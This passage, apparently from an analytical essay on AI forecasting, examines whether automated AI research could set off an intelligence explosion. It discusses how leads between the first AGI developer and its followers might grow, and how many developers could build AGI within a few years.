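Past patterns may not continue if AI takes over the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do research and development (R&D) that makes AI better or cheaper to run. The developer then has more and better AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve AI faster still. Once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

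New ideas also get harder to find. Whether the loop speeds up depends on a number r, roughly how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes AI 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, which more than makes up for the harder problems. If r is below 1, progress slows. Estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

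Several things could slow AI research. Researchers need chips for experiments, and those experiments may have to get larger as models do. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and useful data may run out. Training a new model also takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, so even a very fast research team would have to wait for some results.

When progress is faster, the same lag in time means a larger gap in capability. Suppose a follower is six months behind and both developers gain 15 ECI points a year, which makes the gap 7.5 points. If each developer's pace doubles when it reaches a certain level, the follower can still be six months behind, but the gap grows to 15 points. At ten times the pace, it would be 75 points, or five years of progress at today's rate.

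If only the leader speeds up, the lag eventually grows. Suppose the leader and follower both gain 15 points a year, with the follower six months behind, and the leader then starts gaining 30. For the first six months, the follower is still passing levels the leader reached before it sped up, so the lag stays at six months. After a year, the lag is nine months, and the follower would need another 18 months to reach the leader's current level. A leader can therefore be pulling away for months before the measured lag increases.

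The most dramatic forecasts imply very large gaps between the leader and its followers. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that automated research could multiply effective compute by 100,000 or more in a year. At a constant growth rate, a six-month lead would then mean about a 300-fold advantage in effective compute, compared with about fourfold when effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

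A leader's economic gains can also widen its lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two economies competing over AGI. In some simulations, the follower catches up because technology spreads and the leader can't expand quickly. In others, a modest lead becomes lasting dominance, even without AI improving itself, because the leader learns from using its AI widely or spends the profits on more hardware. The model assumes that AGI can do any human job and works reliably, so it shows that these outcomes are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

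But none of this by itself delays a follower's arrival at AGI. A follower that is a year away from AGI will still get there in a year if the leader's research becomes ten times as fast. So the number of builders can grow as Yudkowsky predicted while the first one moves far ahead of the rest.

### Has research already sped up?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast overall as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the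 true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but wasn't confident that it had identified every bottleneck.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public figures also vary with the method of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when one includes models from other companies.

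In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, roughly estimates that researchers would have to be about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If both matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery without more chips for experiments takes four times as much research work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further.

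That is close to what Anthropic's staff say. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Staff using Mythos 5 had reported half that a few months earlier. These figures come partly from informal polls, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

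There is also evidence against a large speed-up. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reports that models doing real work inside two leading companies succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The usual extrapolation from benchmarks predicts several hours. The task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had expected. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it.

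These findings are compatible with a real speed-up. A researcher can gain a lot from a tool that fails often if the failures are easy to spot, and METR heard that most of the gain came from AI assisting people. But the findings are evidence against the idea that AI could soon run the research alone. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point about METR's findings. He wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, though the pace could increase further.

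Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff have moved their dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's results that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their most aggressive model less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI researchers good enough to replace all its human ones, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. If both happened, a follower six months behind could still lack fully automated researchers when the leader already had something like AGI.

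Most experts were less sure before METR's study. In a pilot survey described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters put the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast within a few years at 18%, even if AI outperformed people on month-long research projects.

A speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times seems most likely at Anthropic, with AI responsible for a good part of it. This should have had little effect on measured lags so far. The Indian Express reports that much of the acceleration comes from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. The usual lag of six to seven months is measured between released models, so the true lead could be growing without changing that figure.

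### Do followers get faster too?

Followers also use AI to write code and run experiments, and the tools they can get may be only months behind the leader's. The staff estimated that Mythos 5 already gave about half the productivity gain of the best internal model. Most followers can't use Mythos 5 freely, but Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming, the skill that matters most for this work. If automated research spreads with the usual lag, followers will speed up about half a year after the leaders do.

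Followers that build AGI would still have fewer chips to run it on than the leader. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of computing for experiments. A follower with as many human researchers as the leader and a sixteenth of its chips would make discoveries a quarter as fast. If AI does all the research, the follower also has only a sixteenth of the research labour, so it makes discoveries a sixteenth as fast. Automation could make a shortage of chips a much bigger handicap. The model probably overstates this effect, since a million AI researchers would duplicate a lot of each other's work, and followers can copy some discoveries.

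How much other developers can copy depends on secrecy. Anthropic told METR it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and McCandlish worried about giving others "a roadmap". This suggests at least some of what makes Anthropic faster is easy to describe and use elsewhere, so other developers might get it from former employees or by theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a fully automated AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the weights. In October 2026, *AI #190* reported that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug.

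If the discoveries do spread, automated research will make followers' training runs cheaper sooner. Suppose better methods have been cutting the compute needed 6-fold a year. At twice the pace, they would cut it 36-fold a year, and the $20 billion run would fall to $100 million in 1.4 years instead of 2.6. If the leader keeps its discoveries to itself, followers will have to wait until their own research produces the savings.

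### If AGI needs a new idea, or a huge number of chips

AGI may require a method that nobody has yet found. If the method is simple and works on existing models, many developers could adopt it quickly, as they did with the reasoning methods behind o1. DeepSeek needed only about $300,000 of computing to turn its base model into R1. Any group that could download a good open-weight base model and afford a similar amount of computing might be able to build AGI, even if it could never have trained the base model itself. This is the easiest way for many groups to build AGI within months of the first.

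But the same method might need far more computing to be useful. OpenAI's o3 cost roughly $3,000 per puzzle at a high setting, and an early AGI might need to run thousands of copies or think for days to do a month's work. In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht argues that access to the best AI will stay scarce partly because serving each user takes so many chips.

High running costs would also limit who could build an AGI, because reinforcement learning involves running the model on huge numbers of tasks. Large followers would be less constrained. If a leader's chips could do the work of a million researchers, a follower with a sixteenth as many chips would have the equivalent of over 60,000, far more than any AI company employs. A small developer with a ten-thousandth as many chips would have the equivalent of 100, so it might eventually be able to train an AGI but get little use from it.

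### A few followers or many?

A few well-funded followers would probably be able to build an AGI within a year or two of the first, with a chance of around 80%. Within three weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI came close to its hacking results, so the second AGI may already be in training when the first appears. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all have chips and experienced staff. At the usual lag, one or two Chinese developers would follow within the first year, though a chip shortage could delay them. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, which is longer than the measured lag but consistent with this estimate.

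This judgement could be wrong if AGI depends on a secret that nobody else finds, or needs so much computing power that only one company has enough chips. A leader using automated research might also buy up most of the world's new chips. The leader's faster research is a weaker objection, because followers can still reach the first AGI's level even if the leader is far beyond it by then.

It is much less likely that many actors, say 30 or more independent developers, could build an AGI within two years of the first. The chance might be 15% to 20%, mostly because AGI might need only a cheap method that works on open-weight models. Nine years after the transformer made today's language models possible, perhaps a dozen developers are near the frontier. If costs fall as fast as the catch-up estimates suggest, $100 million could be enough for the final training run after about two years, but a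 new developer would also need time to hire staff, get chips and make its own mistakes.

If hardware and methods keep improving, there will more likely than not be 30 builders of AGI three to five years after the first. At the slowest rate of improvement in the table, the cost of the final training run falls to $100 million after 3.9 years. At faster rates it gets there sooner, which leaves weaker developers time to learn. The number of organisations able to run a copy could grow much sooner. If a follower reached AGI after seven months and released the weights, thousands of organisations could have it that day, long before most of them could build one.
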